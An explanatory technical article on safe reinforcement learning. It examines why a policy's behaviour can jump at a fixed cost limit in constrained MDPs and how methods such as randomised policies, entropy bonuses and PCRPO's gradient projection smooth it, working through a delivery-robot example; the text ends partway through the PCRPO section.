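# Fixed cost limits in safe reinforcement learning: why behaviour can jump at the threshold, and how the change can be smoothed

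## What is a cost limit, and what can change abruptly around it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that rates the result. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate number, the cost, which measures harm. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost below a limit that a designer sets.

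Suppose a delivery robot drives along a city pavement. Its state is its position, speed and distance to the nearest pedestrian, as measured by its sensors. Its actions are steering and throttle commands. It earns reward for speed and incurs a cost of 1 for each near-collision. One run from the depot to a doorstep is an episode. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and training changes this rule. Because pedestrians move unpredictably, the same policy produces different totals on different runs, so the relevant measure is the expected return, the average total reward over many episodes. The expected cost is the average total cost. Many papers discount both by multiplying the reward or cost received $t$ steps into the episode by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that later events count for less.

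Instead of setting a cost limit, a designer could subtract a fine from the reward for each near-collision. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, shows the problem with this using a car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is the most profitable policy. The remedy is to choose an acceptable collision rate at the start and adjust the fine during training until the car meets it. This adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, covered in its own section below. The research paper behind the announcement, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, adds that nobody can work out the right fine from the desired level of safety before training. A fine that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may prevent the agent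 from learning anything.

They also justify having a limit at all, arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. The limit marks that point. This is easier to accept for wear on the robot's tyres than for near-collisions, where the twenty-fourth is presumably about as bad as the twenty-sixth.

### The constrained problem

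The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs and a limit for each. Researchers usually trace it to Eitan Altman, whose book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, who minimises one cost while keeping the others under set limits. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) had already considered how to maximise one discounted reward under several such limits. It also proves that the best policy needs very little randomness. With $M$ limits, it uses at most $M$ more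 actions than a policy with no randomness, so a robot with one limit has to choose randomly in at most one state, between two actions.

With one cost, the problem reads

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_r(\pi)$ its expected return, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected cost, and $d$ the cost limit, which papers also call the threshold or the budget. The margin is $d - J_c(\pi)$. If the limit is 25 and the robot averages 20 near-collisions per run, the margin is 5; if it averages 28, the margin is −3. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite sign, $J_c(\pi) - d$, and calls this the constraint residual.

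The region around a zero margin matters because the best permitted policy is usually there. Fan and colleagues prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit, then the best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly $d$. The reason is that policies can be mixed. Suppose the limit is 25 near-collisions, a cautious policy averages 15, and a reckless policy with the highest possible reward averages 65. A robot that drives recklessly on one run in five and cautiously on the other four averages $0.8 \times 15 + 0.2 \times 65 = 25$. It respects the limit and has a higher average reward than the cautious robot, so the cautious policy can't be the best one permitted. The same argument rules out any other policy whose expected cost is below the limit.

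The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and it carries over to neural networks only if the network can represent the best policy. Fan and colleagues observe that, in practice, standard gradient methods often settle below the limit. Still, a method that is reasonably good at finding reward will push the policy towards the limit, so whatever happens on either side of it will happen often.

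### How training moves a policy

In most current work, the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, which training adjusts. The policy gradient $g_r$ is the direction of a small change in $\theta$ that raises expected reward fastest, and $g_c$ is the direction that raises expected cost fastest. To estimate $g_r$, the algorithm runs the current policy and compares each action's result with the policy's average result from the same state. The difference is called the action's advantage. The algorithm then adjusts $\theta$ to make actions with a positive advantage more probable.

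A small step of size $\alpha$ in a direction $v$ changes expected reward by about $\alpha\langle g_r, v\rangle$ and expected cost by about $\alpha\langle g_c, v\rangle$. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly similar directions. Raising reward and cutting cost conflict when $\langle g_r, g_c\rangle$ is positive. The change that makes the delivery robot faster then also brings it closer to pedestrians, and a step that cuts cost undoes some of the gain in reward.

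A critic is an additional network that predicts how much reward or cost still lies ahead. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) trains a critic for cost, called a safety critic. At each step, its prediction is fitted to the cost just incurred plus $\gamma$ times its own prediction for the next step. Adding the cost already incurred in the episode to the critic's prediction gives a running forecast of the total. An algorithm may therefore compare $d$ with either the average cost over a batch of recent episodes or a critic's forecast in the middle of one. Both are estimates, so an algorithm that reacts sharply when the number crosses $d$ will sometimes be reacting to noise.

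### What the limit applies to

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint, three of which are enough for this section.

| Limit on | Condition | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $J_c(\pi) \le d$ | Runs average at most 25 near-collisions, though a single run may have more |
| The cost of every episode | Total cost of an episode is at most $d$ with probability 1 | No run ever has more than 25 |
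| Every single state | Cost at each step is at most a per-step ceiling with probability 1 | With a ceiling below 1, no near-collision ever happens |

The robot that is reckless on about one run in five meets the limit on average cost exactly, even though it has about 65 near-collisions on each reckless run. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that the average counts rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, which can lead to riskier behaviour. They propose measuring severity by how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

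According to Wachi and colleagues, stricter limits usually bring more safety and less reward. Algorithms that limit average cost or the cost of a whole episode are typically designed to satisfy the limit once training has converged, while those that limit the cost of each step are typically designed to satisfy it during training as well. Average cost is still the most popular choice, largely because it has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so existing algorithms need little change.

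Papers in this literature use the word "hard" in different senses, which causes confusion. In *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), a hard constraint means that the agent never enters an unsafe state, and any positive limit on average cost, such as 25, is soft. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) write in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that restricts average cost, can nearly guarantee "hard constraints". There the word can only mean that the algorithm tries to keep the average under its limit at every update. Older surveys classify constraints in other ways. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes one survey that separates soft, probabilistic and hard constraints, and another that separates cumulative constraints from instantaneous ones.

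Here, a hard constraint is a safety requirement that bans any violation. A fixed cost limit is a number $d$ that stays the same during training, and it may permit some harm. When $d = 0$, the limit is equivalent to a hard constraint, because costs are never negative and so an average of zero means that no cost occurs, apart from events of probability zero.

### The usual test environments

Most of the experiments take place in simulation. Safety Gym has three robots (a simple point-like vehicle, a wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo") and three main tasks: reach a goal, press the correct button, and push a box. Hazardous zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving obstacles stand in the way, and the simulator rearranges them at the start of every episode. By default, the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues let the human designer choose the limit.

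*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and enlarged that suite, added robots and tasks with speed limits, and reported results at a limit of 25, now the usual figure. Without discounting, that limit allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. In the task where the point robot visits a series of goals, PPO, an ordinary policy gradient algorithm that ignores cost, averaged about 48 unsafe steps. A version of a related algorithm with an adjustable penalty averaged about 23 and kept 72% of PPO's reward. *OmniSafe* (2023), often mentioned alongside these two suites, is research software that works with popular environments, not a set of environments. *CRAX* (2026) is a newer benchmark that emphasises speed.

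Scores on such benchmarks can also change abruptly at the limit. One ranking rule that Ray and colleagues suggest places every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that respects it. If the limit is 25, an agent with an expected cost of 24.9 and a poor reward ranks above one with an expected cost of 25.1 and an excellent reward, although their safety records are nearly the same.

### Three things that can jump

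People who complain about abrupt behaviour at a cost limit conflate three events. These have different causes, so fixing one may not help with the others.

The best policy can jump as the designer moves the limit. Suppose the designer lowers $d$ from 25 to 24 and finds the best permitted policy for each value. The robot might cut through a crowded market square when $d$ is 25 but go around it when $d$ is 24. Both policies are the best for their limits, however they were found, so any such jump comes from the map, the costs and the set of available policies, and a gentler training rule will not remove it.

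The policy can also jump from one training update to the next while the limit stays fixed. The simplest cause is a hard switch, a training rule that uses only the reward on one side of the limit and only the cost on the other. CRPO, an algorithm from 2021, works this way. If the limit is 25, an estimated cost of 24.9 leads to an update that aims to raise reward, while 25.1 leads to one that aims to cut cost, even if the whole difference comes from a few unlucky episodes in the batch. Wagner and colleagues report that CRPO tends to oscillate between the two kinds of update. Swings in cost during training don't prove that there is a switch, though. Ji and colleagues saw expected cost oscillate around the limit under CPO and, more conspicuously, under PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which has no such switch and adjusts its penalty gradually. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that average cost over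 training can hide these swings, since a run with violent oscillations can have the same average as a perfectly steady one.

Finally, even after training, when the policy is fixed, the action can change abruptly between nearby states. The robot might drive at full speed with a pedestrian 2.1 metres away but stop at 2.0 metres, or move quickly through most of its run and then freeze after one more near-collision. A reward with a step in it can encourage this. Zhang and Guo start with a rule that gives the agent its ordinary reward if the cost so far plus the safety critic's forecast is at most $d$, and a large negative reward if the total is higher. They then replace the step with a smooth curve, partly because a step provides no useful gradient for training. The step in their rule is in the reward, not the action, and a neural network may blur it, while the critic's errors will shift where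 it occurs. But where a slightly riskier action would push the total over $d$, a policy that maximises such a reward will tend to behave quite differently just below the limit and just above it.

These jumps can occur separately. An algorithm may change the policy in small, even steps throughout training and still produce one that brakes suddenly. The policy may also change sharply between updates while each version steers the robot smoothly from state to state.

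## Does the best policy itself jump when the limit moves?

The best policy usually does not jump if the limit applies to average cost and the robot may choose actions at random. The best average reward then changes continuously with $d$, and so does the share of time the robot spends on each action in each state. If the robot must follow one fixed route, or every run must respect the limit, the best policy can change completely at one value of $d$.

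### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Expected reward is a complicated function of the policy. An early action changes which states come later, so the probabilities of actions at different steps multiply together. The problem becomes much simpler with visit frequencies as the variables. The occupancy measure $\rho(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

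$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step of an episode has weight 0.1, the second 0.09, and so on, and the weights add to 1. Expected cost is then a weighted sum of the frequencies $\rho(s,a)$, given by $J_c = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, and expected reward has the same form. If the delivery robot spends twice as much time at full speed beside pedestrians, that part of its cost doubles.

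Some tables of frequencies are impossible, since the robot can't be in the market square more often than it starts there, arrives there or stays there. For every state $s$, the frequencies have to balance:

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

Here $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s \mid s', a')$ is the probability of moving to $s$ after taking action $a'$ in $s'$. The constrained problem is to maximise $\sum \rho\, r$ subject to these balance equations, $\rho \ge 0$, and $\sum \rho\, c \le (1-\gamma)d$. This is a linear program, meaning that the objective and all the constraints are linear in $\rho$. Dividing each $\rho(s,a)$ in a solution by the sum of $\rho$ over all actions in $s$ gives the policy's probability of taking $a$ in $s$. If that sum is zero, the robot never visits $s$, and the policy can take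 any action there.

Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, justify the change of variables with a theorem from Altman's book. Every policy, including one with a memory of past states, has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state. The possible occupancy measures are exactly the mixtures of those of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. So a robot that drives recklessly on one run in five could get the same average reward and cost from a single policy that randomises its actions during each run.

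The limit $d$ appears only on the right-hand side of one inequality, and this strongly affects whether the solution jumps.

### Three routes

Suppose the robot chooses one of three routes at the depot and makes no further decisions. Route A goes around the town centre, with reward 10 and cost 0. Route B crosses one busy street, with reward 16 and cost 2. Route C cuts through the market, with reward 20 and cost 5. The occupancy measure is then the probabilities of choosing A, B and C.

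If the robot must commit to one route, it takes A when the limit $d$ is below 2, B when it is at least 2 but below 5, and C when it is 5 or more. The reward jumps from 10 to 16 at $d = 2$ and from 16 to 20 at $d = 5$.

If the agent can choose at random and the limit applies only to average cost, the best policy changes gradually. At $d = 1$, the agent can take A and B equally often, which gives an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 13. As $d$ rises from 0 to 2, the best probability of B rises steadily from 0 to 1. From 2 to 5, C gradually replaces B.

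| Limit $d$ | Best single route | Its reward | Best mixture | Its average reward | Reward gained per extra unit of $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | A 50%, B 50% | 13 | 3 |
| 1.9 | A | 10 | A 5%, B 95% | 15.7 | 3 |
| 2.1 | B | 16 | B 96.7%, C 3.3% | 16.13 | 4/3 |
| 3.5 | B | 16 | B 50%, C 50% | 18 | 4/3 |
| 6 | C | 20 | C 100% | 20 | 0 |

The last column gives the extra reward that the robot could earn if the designer allowed one more unit of cost. This is the slope of the reward curve, and it jumps from 3 to 4/3 at $d = 2$ and from 4/3 to 0 at $d = 5$. The reward and the mixture do not jump when the limit moves.

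The same pattern holds in larger problems. Mixing the occupancy measures of the best policies for two limits equally gives a policy that respects the average of the two limits and earns the average of the two rewards. The best reward at the middle limit is therefore at least that high, so the curve of best reward against $d$ is concave. For a finite problem, the curve consists of straight pieces. A robot with two options at each of 20 junctions has over a million deterministic policies, so its curve may have many short pieces, with smaller changes in slope between them than in the three-route case.

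*Lipschitz Continuity of Solutions of Linear Inequalities, Programs and Complementarity Problems* (Mangasarian and Shiau, 1985) proves that if a linear program has a solution both before and after a change to its right-hand side, then every old solution has a new solution within a constant times the size of the change. The constant depends only on the coefficients in the conditions. For the CMDP, this means that a small change in $d$ never forces a large change in the optimal occupancy measure.

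Even when a nearby solution exists, a solver may not find it. If a fourth route had the same reward and cost as B, a program that solved the problem afresh for each limit might return B for one limit and the fourth route for the next. According to *A note on the continuity of solutions of parametric linear programs* (1990), the solution is either a continuous function of the right-hand side of the constraints or a set of solutions that changes continuously, depending on degeneracy. For the second case, the note includes an algorithm that picks a continuous path through the set.

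Zadorojniy and Shwartz study the case of one limit on average cost, where the best policy needs at most one random choice between two actions. They show that over a range of limits, only the odds of that choice change. Their proof keeps the same multipliers across the range and changes only the right-hand side of the constraints, so the multiplier on cost also stays the same. In the three-route case, the best policy chooses randomly between A and B for limits from 0 to 2, and between B and C for limits from 2 to 5.

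### Why a fixed price behaves differently

Penalising the robot for each unit of cost does not produce the same smooth behaviour. If the robot maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, the scores are 10 for A, $16 - 2\lambda$ for B and $20 - 5\lambda$ for C. A scores highest when $\lambda$ is above 3, B when it is between 4/3 and 3, and C when it is below 4/3. As $\lambda$ falls through 3, the robot's cost jumps from 0 to 2, and as it falls through 4/3, the cost jumps from 2 to 5. No value of $\lambda$ leads to a single route with an average cost of 1, because no such route exists.

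The difference arises because the limit is on the right-hand side of the linear program, while the price changes the coefficients of the objective. Mangasarian and Shiau's result does not extend to those coefficients. Their counterexample has two variables: maximise $(1+\delta)x_1 + x_2$ subject to $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, with neither variable negative. The solution puts everything on $x_1$ when $\delta$ is slightly positive and everything on $x_2$ when it is slightly negative. The choice between routes A and B switches in the same way when $\lambda$ is close to 3.

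At exactly $\lambda = 3$, A and B tie with a score of 10, so the half-and-half mixture is one of the best choices. Always taking A, which uses none of the allowed cost, and always taking B, which has twice the allowed cost of 1, score just as well, so the robot can't work out the right odds from $\lambda$ alone. This $\lambda$ does give the right value, since the best score, 10, plus $\lambda d = 3$ equals 13, the best reward under the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves this agreement for constrained reinforcement learning with a sufficiently general class of policies.

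*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken belief that knowing the optimal price is enough to find the best policy. It allows an exception for extreme limits, where one objective dominates. In the three-route case, any price above 3 gives the right answer for $d = 0$, and a price of zero does so for any limit of 5 or more. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic best policy, but a constrained one may have none. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) adds that, without limits, one deterministic policy can be best from every starting point. Under a limit, the best policy generally depends on where episodes start, which is why Zadorojniy and Shwartz fix the starting distribution throughout.

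*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less contrived example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base. From the base it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem exactly. Suppose the agent instead earns 1 point per step at the base, $\lambda_1$ points per step in the first region and $\lambda_2$ in the second. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, the best policy is to stay in the first region forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the points provide no guidance.

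Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by continuing to adjust the penalty per unit of cost (the Lagrange multiplier) while the agent is operating, and by training a policy that takes the current penalty as an input. In the three-route case with $d = 1$, suppose the penalty starts at 2.95 and, after each run, increases by 0.1 times that run's cost minus the limit. The robot takes B, at cost 2, and the penalty rises to 3.05. It then takes A, at cost 0, and the penalty falls back to 2.95. The average cost is 1 and the average reward is 13, the same as for the best mixture, although the robot switches routes on every run. Under their assumptions, they prove that the long-run average meets its requirements with probability 1 and that the expected reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The guarantee applies to the sequence of runs, so it no longer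 holds if the adjustment stops and the agent keeps the latest policy.

### What an entropy bonus changes

Another way to avoid the jump is to reward randomness itself. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. If the robot maximises its average score plus $\tau$ times the entropy, where $\tau$ is called the temperature, its best probability for route $i$ is proportional to

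$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r_i - \lambda c_i}{\tau}\right).$$

With $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 3$, the scores of 10, 10 and 5 produce probabilities of 49.8%, 49.8% and 0.3%. The average cost is about 1.01 and the average reward about 13.02. Raising $\lambda$ to about 3.013 brings the average cost to 1, so a fixed $\lambda$ can produce the desired average cost when the bonus rewards mixing. If $\lambda$ falls from 3.1 to 2.9, the average cost rises from 0.91 to 1.12, whereas without the bonus it jumps from 0 to 2.

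The temperature determines how gradual the change is. At $\tau = 0.1$, the same change in $\lambda$ moves the average cost from 0.24 to 1.76, which is continuous but might well look like a jump in practice. At $\tau = 5$ the average cost changes gradually, but the robot takes the market route on about 16% of runs even at $\lambda = 3$. It then earns 14.09 at an average cost of 1.62, while the best mixture with that cost would earn 14.86.

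This smoothing depends on finding the best policy again for each value of the multiplier. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the policy is held fixed, the best multiplier still jumps from zero to its maximum when the policy's cost crosses the limit.

### Where jumps remain

Random choice is often unwelcome in a deployed machine. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write that real applications often require deterministic policies for reliability, safety and traceability. Without random choice, the three-route case has only three possible pairs of reward and cost,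 so the best reward rises in steps as the limit is raised. The height of the steps depends on the map. If the robot had fifty routes with costs between 0 and 5, it would probably lose much less by committing to one.

Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the problem harder to solve. Linear programming efficiently finds the best randomised policy under a limit on average cost, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* shows that near-optimal deterministic policies can be found in polynomial time, both for limits on average cost and for some stricter limits.

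Montenegro and colleagues train a policy with random noise added to its actions or parameters, then switch the noise off. They prove that under certain conditions this converges to the best deterministic policy. The method suits continuous actions such as speed, where the robot can settle on an intermediate value. If the robot must choose among separate routes, simply taking the most probable one at the end would bring back the jump. In the entropy example with $\tau = 1$, A is slightly more probable than B when the Lagrange multiplier is 3.01 and slightly less probable when it is 2.99, so the final cost would be 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

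The staircase can disappear when the state varies continuously. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) considers discounted problems in which neither the starting distribution nor the transitions give any single state a positive probability. Deterministic policies can then achieve every combination of average reward and cost that randomised ones can. Suppose the robot measures the air temperature at the depot, which affects nothing else. It could take B whenever the reading is below the median and A otherwise. The robot then makes no random choice, but its average cost is still 1, and the cut-off moves smoothly as the designer moves the limit. However, behaviour now jumps at the cut-off, where two nearly identical temperatures lead to different routes.

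The jump is harder to smooth when the limit applies to every run. If no run may cost more than 1.99, even a small chance of taking B breaks the rule, so randomising doesn't help. The best reward jumps from 10 to 16 when the limit reaches 2. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a rule like this, where the running total of cost must never exceed the budget. It proves that the best value is continuous in the rewards but can be "highly discontinuous" in the costs and the budget. The proof uses an example where the solution only just fits the budget, so a slightly smaller budget or a slightly higher cost reduces the best value to zero.

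The same sensitivity can appear partway through a run. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) notes that when costs vary continuously, a small change in the remaining budget "may totally change the policy" from then on. It also suggests that this is unusual in many real applications, including games and robotics, because policies there tend to vary smoothly with the total budget near its set value. That is more a plausible assumption than a result, and a robot with three very different routes would be an exception. As an alternative, the paper suggests replacing the ban on exceeding the budget with a loss proportional to the excess.

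Even when the limit applies to average cost and the policy can randomise freely, the policy can change sharply in states that the robot rarely visits. Zadorojniy and Shwartz warn that the best policy is not continuous in general. This is compatible with the result of Mangasarian and Shiau, which concerns visit frequencies rather than action probabilities. Suppose the robot spends 0.1% of its discounted time in the market square. Moving that 0.1% from walking pace to full speed hardly changes the occupancy measure, but it completely reverses the policy in the square. If the robot never enters the square at one limit and occasionally does at a slightly higher one, its behaviour there goes from arbitrary to precisely determined. The difference barely affects the averages, but it might matter to a pedestrian in the square.

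Zadorojniy and Shwartz also identify when this can't happen. If a new policy only changes the odds among actions that the old best policy already used, it is the best policy for its own level of cost. The problem can arise when the best policy for a new limit uses an action the robot never took before.

Finally, a limit can be too low for any policy to meet. Suppose a narrow depot gate adds one unavoidable near-collision to every run, so the costs of A, B and C become 1, 3 and 6. At $d = 1$ the robot takes A, but at $d = 0.99$ no policy is permitted. Mangasarian and Shiau's theorem does not apply here, since it assumes a solution exists both before and after the change. With no best policy, what the robot does depends entirely on how its designers wrote the algorithm.

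A similar break can occur even if the limit stays fixed. If $d = 0$ and the cost of A is 0.01 instead of 0, the permitted set becomes empty, although the map has hardly changed. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, examined how the best value and policy respond to small changes in costs and transition probabilities, which matters for controllers that learn these quantities as they operate. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, established conditions under which the best value and policy remain stable. Setting the limit somewhat above the lowest achievable cost avoids this failure, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume such a gap in their guarantee.

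### Why the best policy lies on the limit

Fan and colleagues proved that the best permitted policy has a cost equal to the limit $d$ whenever every unconstrained optimum has a cost above it. Their theorem relies on mixing, and occupancy measures also show how much mixing is possible. Let $\rho^*$ be the occupancy measure of a permitted policy with a cost below $d$, and $\rho_r$ that of an unconstrained optimum.

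Now form the mixture $(1-t)\rho^* + t\rho_r$. This is a valid occupancy measure, and because cost is linear in $\rho$, it respects the limit as long as

$$t \le \frac{d - J_c(\rho^*)}{J_c(\rho_r) - J_c(\rho^*)}.$$

The right-hand side is positive, so some mixing is possible. Any positive $t$ gives a higher reward than $\rho^*$, because no permitted policy earns as much as an unconstrained optimum. With $d = 3.5$ and route B as the candidate, $t$ can be $(3.5 - 2)/(5 - 2) = 1/2$. Taking C on half of the runs then raises the average reward from 16 to 18.

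The argument fails if the robot can't mix routes. At $d = 3.5$, the best single route is B, whose cost leaves a margin of 1.5. Fan and colleagues also give a local version of the theorem that doesn't require a global optimum. For a policy slightly below the limit, a small step along the cost gradient $g_c$ uses up part of the margin, and each unit used changes the reward by about $\langle g_r, g_c\rangle / \|g_c\|^2$. If this rate is positive, the robot can gain reward by using more of the margin. If it is zero or negative, that step doesn't increase the reward, so a policy below the limit is not always giving up reward.

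Where the rate is positive, exceeding the limit would still increase reward. With $d = 1$ in the three-route case, another 0.1 of average cost would add 0.3 of reward. An update based on reward alone will therefore push a policy at the limit over it, and a hard switch at $d$ will have to act repeatedly.

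## Why does switching between reward and cost updates cause oscillation?

A hard switch between reward and cost updates causes oscillation because, near the limit, a reward update usually raises the expected cost and a cost update lowers it. The policy therefore keeps crossing the limit unless the steps shrink. The best-known method that switches this way is constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) proposed.

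### CRPO's rule and its guarantee

At each update, CRPO trains reward and cost critics on the current policy and uses the cost critic to estimate the expected cost. If the estimate is at most $d + \eta$, where $\eta$ is a small tolerance, CRPO takes one step to increase reward. Otherwise, it takes one step to reduce cost. If several costs are over their limits, it picks any one of them to reduce.

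The rule is easy to add to an existing policy gradient algorithm, and training can start from a policy that breaks the limit. Xu and colleagues see the immediate switch as an advantage over a Lagrange multiplier, which may take many updates to fall after the policy is back within the limit and holds down reward until it does.

Suppose the delivery robot's limit is 25 and the tolerance is zero. Every reward update adds 2 to the expected cost, and every cost update removes 3. Starting from 24, the cost goes to 26, 23, 25, 27 and 24, and then the sequence repeats. The cost averages exactly 25, yet it exceeds the limit after two updates in every five. Longer training doesn't help, because nothing in the rule ends the cycle. Halving both steps halves the swing, from 4 to 2, but also slows learning.

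CRPO's convergence guarantee does not rule out this cycle. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Xu and colleagues prove that after $T$ updates the shortfall in reward and the excess over the cost limit are, with high probability, both at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of updates halves the bounds. A version for neural networks adds an error that shrinks as the network gets wider.

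However, the bounds apply to a policy that the algorithm draws at random from those at which it took a reward step. In the example, these policies have costs of 24, 23 and 25. The ones with costs of 26 and 27 led to cost steps, so they are excluded. The bound on cost follows almost directly, since a policy qualifies only if its estimated cost is at most $d + \eta$. The bound on reward is harder to prove, and it holds on average over the draw.

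Neither bound covers the last policy, which is the one an engineer would normally keep. In the example, if training stops at an arbitrary point, that policy is over the limit two times in five. The theorem also assumes a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so longer planned runs have smaller steps and smaller swings. With a fixed step size, the swings don't shrink when the planned run is longer.

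Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two costs. CRPO kept the costs almost exactly at their limits, while a multiplier method tended to enforce them too strongly or too weakly. But the published curves are averages over ten runs, so they don't rule out oscillation within each run. Averaging ten copies of the five-update cycle, each at a different point, would also give a nearly flat line at 25.

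On the two-link arm, tolerances from 0.5 to 10 gave almost identical learning curves. That is useful for tuning, but the tolerance only changes the cost at which the algorithm switches between updates, and the switch is still abrupt. With $\eta = 1$, the robot's cost cycles between 24 and 28 and exceeds the limit after three updates in five.

### What a noisy estimate adds

So far we have assumed that the algorithm uses the exact expected cost. Suppose instead that it estimates this cost by averaging 25 runs, and that the cost of a single run has a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is then 4. If the errors are roughly normal, a policy with a true cost of 23 will appear to break the limit about 31% of the time. An unnecessary cost update then lowers its cost to 20. A policy with a true cost of 27 will appear acceptable just as often, and a reward update then raises its cost to 29.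 The cost therefore swings over a wider range than it did without noise.

Averaging 100 runs would cut each of these error rates to about 16%, but would require four times as much data. A critic like CRPO's reuses data more efficiently, but its errors can persist over several updates and push the policy in the same wrong direction each time.

Noise also makes the probability of a cost update rise smoothly as the true cost passes 25, instead of jumping from 0 to 1. But each update is still based entirely on reward or entirely on cost.

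### Conflicting gradients

The cycle also wastes reward when updates that raise reward conflict with updates that cut cost. In *Gradient-Adaptive Pareto Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues object to optimising cost alone after a violation because it may make the agent too cautious to explore. They add that reward and cost sometimes don't compete, in which case ignoring reward has no benefit.

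The obvious remedy is to follow the average of the two directions, $\tfrac12(g_r - g_c)$, but this can fail when one gradient is much longer than the other. Suppose the policy has two parameters, with $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_c = (1.8, -2.4)$. The cost gradient is three times as long as the reward gradient, and the angle between the reward-raising and cost-cutting directions is about 127°. For a small step of size $\alpha$, the changes in reward and cost, in multiples of $\alpha$, are:

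| Direction of the step | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | +1 | +1.8 |
| Cost only | −1.8 | −9 |
| Plain average | −0.4 | −3.6 |
| Average after projection | +0.32 | −2.88 |

A reward step followed by a cost step loses 0.8 of reward overall, and the plain average loses reward as well. The last row comes from PCRPO, the algorithm that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2024 to reduce CRPO's oscillation. It first removes from each gradient the part that lies along the other. If $u_r$ and $u_c$ are the two gradients scaled to length 1, the results are

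$$\tilde g_r = g_r - \langle g_r, u_c\rangle\,u_c, \qquad \tilde g_c = g_c - \langle g_c, u_r\rangle\,u_r.$$

To first order, a step along $\tilde g_r$ leaves cost unchanged, and a step against $\tilde g_c$ leaves reward unchanged. PCRPO moves in the direction $\tfrac12(\tilde g_r - \tilde g_c)$. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the reward-raising and cost-cutting directions, reward rises by about $\tfrac12\alpha\|g_r\|^2\sin^2\varphi$ and cost falls by about $\tfrac12\alpha\|g_c\|^2\sin^2\varphi$. When $\varphi$ is 90° or less, the two aims don't conflict, and PCRPO uses the plain average instead. The two formulas agree at 90°, so switching between them causes no jump.

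Gu and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that the projected average is longer than the plain average when the gradients conflict and shorter when they don't. This argument is weak because a larger step size would also lengthen the move, and the two averages point in the same direction when the gradients are equally long. The better reason, shown in the table, is that projection protects the objective with the shorter gradient.

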